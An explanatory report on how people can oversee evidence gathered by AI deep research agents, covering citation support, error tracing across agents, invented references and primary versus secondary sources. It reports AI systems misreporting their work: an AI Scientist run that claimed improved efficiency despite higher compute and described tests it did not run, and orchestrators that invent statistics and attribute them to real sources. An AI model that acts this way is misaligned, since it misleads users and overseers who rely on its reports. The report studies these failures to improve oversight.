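# Human Oversight of Research Evidence Gathered by AI Agents: Source Provenance, Primary and Secondary Evidence, and the Limits of the Search

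## What must a person be able to check when an AI agent gathers the evidence?

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans and runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a long cited report. It is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. *DeepResearch Bench*, which presents 100 test tasks that experts in 22 fields wrote for such agents, says the agents can do hours of manual desk research in minutes.

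*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. For a research report, this means overseeing the evidence base, which consists of the sources, extracted data, labels and claims that the conclusion depends on. Often the only person who will check the answer is the one who asked the question, and they usually receive the finished text and a list of links after most of the choices that shaped the evidence base have been made.

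### One request, from plan to report

Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed outpatient appointments, and wants only studies published since 2020. This example is invented, including all the studies and figures used in it below.

An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others and assembles the final report, first splits the question into smaller tasks for subagents. Subagents can misinterpret these tasks. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its own product, gives an example. Given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Agents can also overlook conditions in the user's request. *Why Your Deep Research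 Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) audited six agents on 100 queries chosen because they were likely to cause errors. Five of the agents were scored on the share of the user's sub-questions and restrictions that they never addressed, which ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. A report can omit a restriction such as "since 2020" without any visible gap.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a search tool's output as a ranked list in which each entry holds a title, an address and a snippet, or short extract. In the research system of *DeepPlanner* (2025), the list stops at ten entries, so the agent doesn't see any lower-ranked results from that search. The agent then screens the results for relevance, sometimes using the snippet alone. Yu and colleagues count relying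 on snippets and stopping before the evidence is complete among the typical errors of search agents. The ranking can also bias which sources an agent chooses. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently preferred content farms, which are sites written to rank high in search engines, to academic PDFs and personal blogs lower down the list. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. The manager never sees the records that the agent passed over, or its reasons.

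Some of the chosen pages will not open, because the link is dead, the site blocks automated visitors or the content is a video that the tool cannot process. When a page does open, the tool may cut off the end. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent truncates each page to 50,000 characters before a smaller model summarises it, and TrajectoryKit's page-summary tool truncates at 200,000. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* reads a page segment by segment, may stop early and returns only a summary of what is relevant to the query. The agent could easily miss a table in the appendix of the manager's best study.

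Data extraction means copying defined facts or figures from each kept source into a table. AI-Q and MS-Agent use a looser process, in which a "researcher" agent writes prose notes with citations, based on summaries and excerpts that a "searcher" has already produced. The orchestrator then writes mainly from this kind of material rather than from the pages. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000.

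Long runs add another round of compression, since a model can take in only so much text at once. In *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a second model sorts the whole history into trusted, untrusted and uncertain entries, and the agent resumes with that summary in place of the history. An entry counts as trusted if the agent's own reasoning trace shows a check against a source. Anthropic warns that aggressive summarising can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. The agent in *ACM* (2026) can recover lost details by querying the original messages, which it saves to disk.

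Finally, the orchestrator writes the report, and the citations may be added afterward. Anthropic's system passes the findings to a separate CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the report to find places for citations. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 mini add citations to their agent's training examples after the text was written. A link in a finished report may therefore point to a passage that fits the sentence but isn't the one it came from. Other pages influence the text but get no link. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) defines the attribution gap as the difference between the number of relevant pages a system reads and the number it cites, and estimates that each extra page read raises the expected number of uncited pages by 13%.

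### The basic terms

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. A decisive claim is one whose failure would change the report's conclusion. A citation points from a claim to a source, and citation support is whether that source says what the claim attributes to it. Provenance is broader than citation because it records the whole path from a source to a claim, including every intermediate step. In the manager's case, that path would run from the page through the excerpt, the summary and the researcher's note to the sentence in the report.

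The primary source for a claim is the document that first recorded the observation, decision or statement. A secondary source reports, summarises or interprets that document.

Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search found, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant. Suppose 40 relevant studies on reminders exist, and the agent keeps 50 records, 30 of them relevant (invented numbers again). Recall is then 30/40, or 75%, and precision is 30/50, or 60%. The manager could work out the precision by reading the 50 records, but not the recall, because the ten relevant studies that the agent missed are not among them.

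Research on citations uses the word "recall" differently. "Citation recall" is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, and it does not measure how many studies the search missed. In 2026, Hirsch and colleagues measured it at 58.7% for AI-Q (with GPT-5.2 as orchestrator), 28.5% for MS-Agent (GPT-5) and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit (gpt-oss-20b).

Such figures usually come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades text, for example by deciding whether a source supports a claim. These judges also make errors. Hirsch and colleagues built a procedure on GPT-5 mini, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of the 50 AI-Q sentences tested.

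### Five questions about one sentence

The manager's report contains this invented sentence and citation: "A 2024 trial found that text-message reminders cut missed appointments by 38% (Northfield Health Review, 2025)." A reviewer can ask five questions about it.

1. Does the source exist? The reviewer looks for the article itself, with its title, publisher and date, since an address that loads may lead to something else. Deep research systems sometimes invent addresses outright. Hirsch and colleagues had to discard every citation whose address did not appear among the pages that the system had really retrieved.

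2. Does it say this? The article has to contain the 38% and tie it to text reminders and missed appointments. A real case from AI-Q shows how a good link can hide a bad claim. A search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would integrate tracking data into joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages said. The researcher agent repeated the statement and attached addresses, the orchestrator summarised the note accurately, and the sentence reached the report with links to genuine articles.

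3. Is it where the fact originates? The *Review* may only be summarising a trial that a hospital published elsewhere. The hospital's paper is then the primary source for the 38%, and the *Review* is a secondary one. For a claim about the *Review*'s own recommendation, the *Review* would be primary.

4. Were the label and the figure taken from it correctly? "Trial" is a label. If the hospital merely compared the months before and after it introduced reminders, the label is wrong even though the number is right. The figure needs the same care: a fall in missed appointments from 13% to 8% is a relative reduction of 38%, but a drop of only five percentage points.

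5. What could the search have missed? A larger study that found no effect may use "SMS" in its title, sit behind a paywall or rank eleventh. To judge this the reviewer needs a search log, the record of where, when and how the search ran and what it could not reach.

The answers are surprisingly independent of one another. The sentence about the 38% could raise no problems on the first four questions and still mislead the manager if the study the agent missed is the better one.

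### Three kinds of human oversight

Writers on AI oversight commonly distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and intervenes on exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows European Union guidelines of 2019, instead describes a human in command, who keeps the final say. These models don't fit research agents well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that their designers had in mind a classifier that gives a person one output at a time, and that approving each action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. For research, it helps more to ask when the person steps in and what information they have at that point.

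In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves a finished report and can follow any of its links. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study that draws on policing, contrasts such reports with the scores that older tools produced, which an official could weigh against knowledge the tool lacked. A general-purpose model produces the fluent analysis that the official would otherwise have written, so a real check means redoing much of the analysis. On this argument, officials save the promised time only to the extent that they relax oversight. The argument is strongest where checking a claim takes about as much work as producing it, and better records can reduce the work of checking. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an auditable research agent as one whose claims independent reviewers can verify with far less effort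 than it took to generate them.

A reviewer can check a sample of the report's claims by tracing each one back to its source. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the report is wrong, which a single approval does not. But it can easily miss a particular decisive claim. For example, if the reviewer checks 20 of 200 claims, that claim has only a one in ten chance of being checked. A sample of the report's claims also can't include studies that the agent left out. To look for those, the reviewer has to sample the rejected records too, if the system kept them.

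Before the agent starts, the manager, or a librarian on the manager's behalf, fixes the databases, the dates, the search terms, the rule for keeping a study, the meaning of "trial" and the records that the system must save. A search is easiest to widen at this stage. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for testing AI agents, in which experts prepare the evaluation in advance and an automated process runs it. Fixing the method in advance does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Rasheed and colleagues describe a run of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI, in which the plan called for tests under several settings. Later revisions of the code effectively tested only one, but the write-up still described them all.

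So the manager would want some of each, and to know whether they work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, because automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output), workload, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluators measure what reviewers detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, not just whether an approval button exists.

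### Why a log of the agent's actions is not enough

Many agent systems keep a log of the queries they sent, the pages they retrieved and the code they ran. Rasheed and colleagues argue that such a log records actions and outputs but doesn't link each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, though defenders say a timestamped log is easy to collect and provides enough traceability. Their main case is another run of The AI Scientist, which was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a model while keeping its accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training used 23% more computing operations and took 18% longer. The manuscript nevertheless reported improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run and what came out, but evaluators still spent hours reconstructing how one led to the other. Rerunning the agent would not have settled this, because agents make different choices from run to run,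 even with identical prompts, as Anthropic notes.

Set against the five questions, an ordinary log leaves a good deal open.

| Question | What the log can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Which address the agent fetched, and whether a page came back | Whether that page is the work the citation names |
| Does it say this? | The text of the page, if the system stored it | Which passage is meant to support the sentence, and whether it does |
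| Is it where the fact originates? | The order in which the agent opened pages | Where the page's author got the fact |
| Were the label and figure taken correctly? | The agent's note, if the system kept it | Whether the note matches the source |
| What could the search have missed? | The queries, their dates and the pages that failed to open | What other queries or databases would have returned |

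Outsiders often have no log to consult. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the steps of commercial agents from what their web pages displayed, because those products generally offered no structured record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 runnable research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Having a second agent review the draft does not replace a log. As Rasheed and colleagues observe, the reviewer often works from the same evidence trail as the writer, so it tests whether the report matches that trail but not whether the trail is sound.

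A fuller trace is much more useful because a person can use it to follow a faulty sentence back to the agent that introduced the error. Hirsch and colleagues did this with the text of the retrieved pages and of the notes that agents passed to each other. They first had to work out, sentence by sentence, which passage each agent had relied on. A system could record these links as it writes, for instance in the provenance graphs that Rasheed and colleagues propose.

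## Where does the link between a claim and its source break, and how often?

The link between a claim and its source can break because the cited work does not exist, because it exists but does not contain the claim, or because the agent had a source but did not cite it. Several studies published in 2026 measured these failures. Their rates vary from a few references in 100,000 to nearly every sentence in a report, largely because the studies count different things.

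### How the link breaks

Some failures begin with the search. A search tool ranks pages by how closely they resemble the query, either in the words they share or through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. A page can therefore rank high because it is on the right topic, even if it doesn't support the claim. In the invented case of the hospital manager, a trial that found no effect of text reminders contains nearly the same words as one that found a large effect, so both rank high for the same query. If the agent cites the wrong trial, the link leads to a relevant page that contradicts the claim.

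Other failures come from agents summarising each other's work, which Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. In one run of Nvidia's AI-Q, a researcher agent described how to make a Google computing service add and remove machines on a schedule, and gave commands for doing it. It cited Google's official documentation, which contains no such commands. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague line about schedules that reflect business hours, and kept the link. This made the error harder to catch, because the summary left out the invented commands, which an engineer could have tried and seen fail.

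A figure can also be copied correctly at every handover and still have the wrong citation. Another AI-Q researcher wrote that large public pension investors hold roughly 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD survey. The figures came from other documents the researcher had read, and the survey does not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation accurately, so comparing the report with the researcher's note would not have revealed the error.

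Systems that add citations after writing, such as Anthropic's, may find no single source passage for a sentence, because the sentence can draw on several pages or on what the model learned in training. Citing during writing has drawbacks too. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) refers to an earlier comparison of the two approaches by Saxena and colleagues, who found a consistent trade-off between how much of the text is cited and how often the citations are correct.

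### Which agent makes the error

Hirsch and colleagues (August 2026) test each agent against its own inputs to locate such errors. They assume the inputs were sound and check what the agent did with them. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, takes the agent's output one sentence at a time and puts each sentence through a series of tests until it fails one or passes them all.

1. Do the agent's inputs support the sentence? The judge copies out every supporting passage, and the procedure checks that each passage appears word for word in the inputs. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
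2. Did the supporting passages have citations? The judge works out which citations belong to each passage, and the procedure drops passages that have none. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. Did the agent pass the citations on? A sentence with no citation at all counts as uncited output. Otherwise the procedure keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests support again. A failure here means insufficient citations.

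An uncited output can be harmless. In an AI-Q report on the investor Warren Buffett, the researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the note correctly but dropped the citation. In a case of insufficient citations, a sentence about the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI cited a press release that supports that sum. But the sentence also said the investment was about 0.5% of annual fee income, a figure the researcher had taken from documents it did not cite.

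This test labels a sentence a "hallucination" if the agent's inputs do not fully support it, even if the sentence is true. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator made points about a Japanese study of food safety that its inputs did not support, but the cited page does discuss some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that those points came from the model's existing knowledge.

The judge is only fairly reliable. It matched the human labels on about three sentences in four, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71.

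Hirsch and colleagues ran the test on 20 English queries from *DeepResearch Bench*, sampling up to ten sentences per agent for each query. When the citations for a sentence in a final report failed to support it, the researchers traced the sentence back through the agents.

| System | Agent and model | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
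| AI-Q | Orchestrator (GPT-5.2) | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner (GPT-5.2) | 22.0% | none |
| AI-Q | Researcher (Nemotron Nano 30B) | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages (Tavily) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page (Tavily) | 3.8% | none |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator (GPT-5) | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (GPT-5 mini) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher (GPT-5 mini) | 46.6% | none |
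| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page (GPT-5 nano) | 0.9% | none |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts from one page (GPT-5 nano) | 6.4% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator (gpt-oss-20b) | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher (gpt-oss-20b) | 50.0% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page (gpt-oss-20b) | 14.9% | none |

Agents that condense a single page make few mistakes, while most agents that combine material from several pages make many. The model matters as well. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit give their searchers almost the same job, but the searcher running on gpt-oss-20b made errors in 14.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 0.9% for the one running on GPT-5 nano. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the agents that hallucinate most also run on weaker models than the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker models explain why these agents hallucinate more, but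 they did not test this by giving every role in one system the same model and comparing the results before and after, so the evidence is only observational.

The tracing assigned 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the tracing starts at the orchestrator and stops as soon as it finds a fault. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that include a fault by the orchestrator, and correcting those faults would reveal some earlier ones.

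The types of error matter more to a reader than their origin. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. For MS-Agent, only about 11% were hallucinations. Its reports sometimes cited the internal codes of the agents' own notes, and Hirsch and colleagues discarded those citations because the codes mean nothing to a reader. Its citation recall of 28.5% therefore reflects a formatting fault as well as unsupported content. TrajectoryKit's errors are much more worrying, because 95% of those in its final reports were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that do not contain them. Its reports nevertheless scored close to MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

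Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies separately on AI-Q, using all 50 English queries in the benchmark. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
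|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% (±3.9) | 87.6% (±3.0) | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% (±4.1) | 94.1% (±2.0) | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% (±3.2) | 91.0% (±2.3) | 52.6 |

Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that help to support their sentence. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far each result could vary by chance. The gains in recall, at about five points, are barely larger than the standard errors, so a repeat with other queries might show little or no gain, although Hirsch and colleagues call the gains substantial. The evidence that using extracts improves precision is somewhat stronger. Both changes are still worth trying because they need few resources and neither noticeably reduced report quality.

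With the added instruction, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors must have made up a larger share. The orchestrator may have started adding citations where it previously gave none, without always choosing the right set.

### Sentences without a citation of their own

A sentence with no citation marker may still be supported, since writers rarely repeat a reference after every sentence. A checker that tests only marked sentences skips all the others, including any that have no source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 50 report-writing tasks, deals with this by sorting every claim in a report into six types.

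Type A claims have their own citation. Type B claims rely on a source cited elsewhere in the same paragraph, and type C claims rely on one cited in an earlier paragraph. Type D covers recaps and structural sentences, type E covers common knowledge and the report's own reasoning, and type F covers specific factual claims with no identifiable source. *DEER* checks types A to C against the cited pages.

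To find the source for an unmarked claim, a model identifies the earlier sentences on which the claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations. If C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences that it depends on, then the set of sources to check is

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …, for every r in R(s).

Han and colleagues illustrate this with a short text on solar cells. The first sentence gives laboratory efficiencies above 45% and cites a source. The second attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials but has no citation, so the first sentence's source is applied to it too. A later claim that the panels could withstand a Category 4 hurricane is type F because nothing earlier in the text supports it.

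When a claim inherits its citation from another sentence, the checker must still confirm that the cited page supports it. A wrong guess about which sentence the claim depends on therefore cannot make an unsupported claim pass by itself, but it can send the checker to the wrong page and make a sound claim fail.

The weak step is sorting claims by type. In the set-up that Han and colleagues chose, GPT-5 mini found 91% of the claims that human annotators had marked. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, was 68 for assigning the six types and 79 for the simpler choice of whether a claim needs checking. The later step, deciding whether a page supports a claim, scored 87. Sorting errors do more damage than the scores suggest, because a factual claim mistaken for common knowledge never gets checked.

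Access to sources makes a large difference on this benchmark. Models without web search scored 1.1 to 2.3 out of 10 on a composite measure of information integrity, while deep research systems scored 5.9 to 7.0.

### Working links to relevant pages that lack the facts

In a study published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues compared 14 models working as research agents with web search. A program extracted the citations from every report and matched them to sentences. For each pair, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. An LLM judge made the last two decisions.

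For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. The share of claim-source pairs that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4, where all the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the pairs passed. A reader who clicked a few links and glanced at the pages would miss this problem. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below its predecessor.

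The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries. In those reports, support ranged from 24% to 51%.

Onweller and colleagues varied how much two of the models could search by capping their tool calls, such as searches and page visits, at seven different levels.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
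| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Between 2 and 150 calls, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was about 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more sources is more likely to mix up which fact came from where.

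#### How far the figures can be trusted

The fact check is strict in that a pair fails if the page contradicts the sentence, if the facts are absent from the page, or if the judge is uncertain. A score of 48% therefore means that the judge did not find support on the page for 52% of the sentences, though they may still be true. The check is lenient in another respect, because facts that are merely "consistent" with the page can pass.

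Measured support rates also depend on how much of each page the judge is given. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They say the fact check used the retrieved source content but do not give a length limit. If they made the same cut there, any figure further down a long page would have counted as unsupported, and the true support rates would be higher than the published ones.

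The method of pairing sentences with citations probably lowers the scores too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has none. It can therefore check an introductory remark or the agent's own inference against a source that was never meant to support it. *DEER* checks whether one sentence depends on another before sharing a citation between them, and Hirsch and colleagues remove sentences that need no citation before testing the rest. The simpler rule could also explain some of the decline in scores as agents search more, if longer research leads to longer passages between citations.

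The samples at low search depth look very small. The paper gives only percentages for each depth, but the smallest counts that match those at two tool calls are 11 out of 14 for GPT-5.4 and 4 out of 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Multiples of those counts would also match. If the smallest counts are the actual ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and about 38% to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, and one different judgment would have moved the Claude Opus 4.6 result by 20 points. The average fall of 42 points is measured from the two models' percentages at this depth.

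GPT-5.4's decline does not depend entirely on that starting point. Its percentages are consistent with 45 of 98 pairs being supported at 10 calls and 20 of 120 at 150 calls. That difference is large, even allowing for the sources and errors that sentences in one report share. But support was still 37% at 100 calls, so the sharp fall at the end appears at only one setting. In the main comparison, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 17% at 150 calls here. For Claude Opus 4.6, the change between 10 and 150 calls could easily be due to chance. More searching may well harm accuracy, but the study has not established by how much or for which models.

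The main comparison may also rest on fewer queries than it seems to. Onweller and colleagues list 130 queries, but the success rates they report for the 14 models, such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%, are all consistent with 30 queries per model, and several are impossible with 130. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people.

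Despite these problems, the order of the three checks is still reliable. Links usually work, pages are usually relevant, and support for the facts is clearly the weakest. The exact percentages are less reliable. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 59% on this fact check, and AI-Q, with GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator, had a citation recall of 59% in the smaller sample tested by Hirsch and colleagues. The match is a coincidence, because the two tests score sentences differently. Recall counts a sentence with no citation as a failure, whereas the fact check leaves it out unless a nearby citation covers it. Hirsch and colleagues also told their judge to rate a sentence "fully supported" if the documents supported most of its information, which is an easier test for a sentence with several facts.

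### References to works that do not exist

Invented references are the simplest failure to define, since a cited work either exists or it doesn't. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 20% and 91% of the references that language models suggested were fictitious. Agents that search first invent references less often because they can cite the pages they retrieved, although some still make up web addresses. The two largest counts of invented references come from audits of published papers and preprints, not of agents' reports, and their totals are very different.

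In *Fabricated citations* (The Lancet, 2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers that appeared in PubMed Central, an open archive, between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one, compared with about 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

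Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also examined about 2.5 million papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a study from Yian Yin's group at Cornell University. The papers came from PubMed Central and three repositories of preprints (papers shared before peer review): arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The team estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

The wider coverage explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 invented references in August 2025, almost two-thirds of their total for that month. That is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive over more than three years. The estimate appears to be scaled up from a 10% sample of papers, but this cannot account for such a large difference.

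The way each group selected references matters much more. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number the database assigns to each work it lists. They looked up each number and investigated the reference when the title on record did not match the title in the paper. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried another work's number. Many invented references were probably among the 23% that the audit excluded, which consisted mostly of websites and books.

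Topaz and colleagues also counted individual cases and tried to avoid labeling real references as fabricated. They used an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen out formatting errors such as shortened titles, and counted a reference as fabricated only if it was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's labels, and precision was 91%. The audit did not estimate recall, so the number of fabricated references it missed is unknown.

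Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented, but could not identify which ones. They searched large databases for the title of every reference, used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were not academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Garbled text and obscure publications have always left some titles unmatched, so they used the rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed the later excess to invention. For example, if 1.5% of a million references had no match before and 1.9% have none now, the estimate would be 4,000 invented references among the 19,000 unmatched ones.

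This method can capture cases that the Lancet audit excluded, but it depends on the ordinary error rate staying constant. If authors began to cite more reports that databases do not list, or if databases became slower to add new work, the excess would grow without any invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, notes that without careful manual checks, such audits give only broad estimates that cannot be attributed directly to hallucination. Zhao and colleagues think their total is, if anything, too low, because they accepted loose matches and looked only for invented titles. The Lancet count is best treated as a minimum, and the larger estimate as a plausible total that could change considerably with the baseline.

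Neither audit shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as other possible causes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. The invented references were all on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields whose papers show stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, but the correlation was moderate (0.44).

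The audits still matter for research agents, because agents read this literature. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, which are listed only because other papers cite them. An agent or person who checks a title there may therefore find an entry even if the work doesn't exist.

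Automated tools help find invented references but raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools in July 2026 on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 had problems such as a wrong title, wrong authors or no trace of the work. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so fewer than half of its warnings were right. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 bad ones. The test was small, and 26 of the problem references came from one document. The paper concludes that a person should check every flagged reference against its identifier, title, authors and place of publication.

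### How often people misreport their sources

Zhao and colleagues regard invented titles as the most detectable form of a larger problem, in which writers cite real works for claims those works do not make. People did this long before language models. Researchers call it a quotation error, where "quotation" means any statement attributed to a reference, not only words in quotation marks.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies in its main analysis and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%) and 11.9% contained a major error (8.4% to 16.6%). The studies varied a great deal. A larger meta-analysis by the same researchers, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and 32,000 quotations, so the 2015 percentages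 indicate only the order of magnitude, and the newer review is the better source for a current baseline.

The error rate of one in four for people is not comparable with the 23% to 61% of pairs that failed the fact check for frontier models. The human figures come from edited and usually peer-reviewed medical articles, while the agents' reports were first drafts on many subjects. Studies of quotation errors start with statements that an author chose to reference, but Onweller and colleagues included sentences that merely stood before a citation, and Hirsch and colleagues counted missing citations as errors. The medical studies also separate major errors from minor ones, so a slightly wrong number need not count as much as a source that contradicts the claim, whereas the fact check allowed only a pass or a failure.

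The graders differ as well. In the medical studies, people with access to the cited article decide whether it supports the statement. In the studies of agents, a language model decides from the text the system retrieved, which may not include the table containing the cited number. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same questions, then have the same reviewers check both sets of reports against the full sources by the same standard.

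## Is the source primary or secondary, and how many independent sources are there?

Every citation in a report can support its sentence even when all the cited pages repeat one press release. The reader then sees several sources agreeing, although there is only one observation, perhaps made by people who wanted that result. To detect this, a reviewer has to check where the fact on each page came from.

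### Primary for which claim?

A source is primary or secondary only in relation to a claim. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system is a primary source for how the company describes the design. It is also primary for the test result it reports, in which a team of Claude agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. But a reader who wants to know whether teams of agents really do better research needs a test by somebody else, because Anthropic sells the system and outsiders cannot rerun its internal test.

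Claims from a source with a stake in the matter are still evidence, but they deserve more weight when they go against the source's interest. In the same post, Anthropic admits that its early agents preferred content farms to better sources. A company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product, so this admission deserves more trust than the 90.2% figure. Anthropic's next statement, that better instructions helped fix the fault, again serves its interest.

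Professions define primary and secondary sources differently. In medicine, a primary study collects its own data on patients, while a systematic review, which finds and combines such studies by a stated method, is secondary research. Guideline writers usually give a good systematic review more weight than a single trial, so "secondary" does not mean lower quality. Historians call a source primary if it comes from the time or the people they are studying. A 1950s textbook on ancient Rome is therefore a secondary source on Rome but a primary source on what schools taught in the 1950s. Journalists tend to ask whether a source has first-hand knowledge, and whether a second source learned of the event independently.

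An instruction to "prefer primary sources" can therefore lead an agent to quite different documents. Some graders of AI systems use a simpler test based on the type of publisher. The scoring guide in *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) equates primary sources with government, educational and scientific ones, and treats news as secondary. Under that rule, a page that relies on a ministry's praise for its own programme has primary support, while a page that relies on a reporter's eyewitness account has only secondary support.

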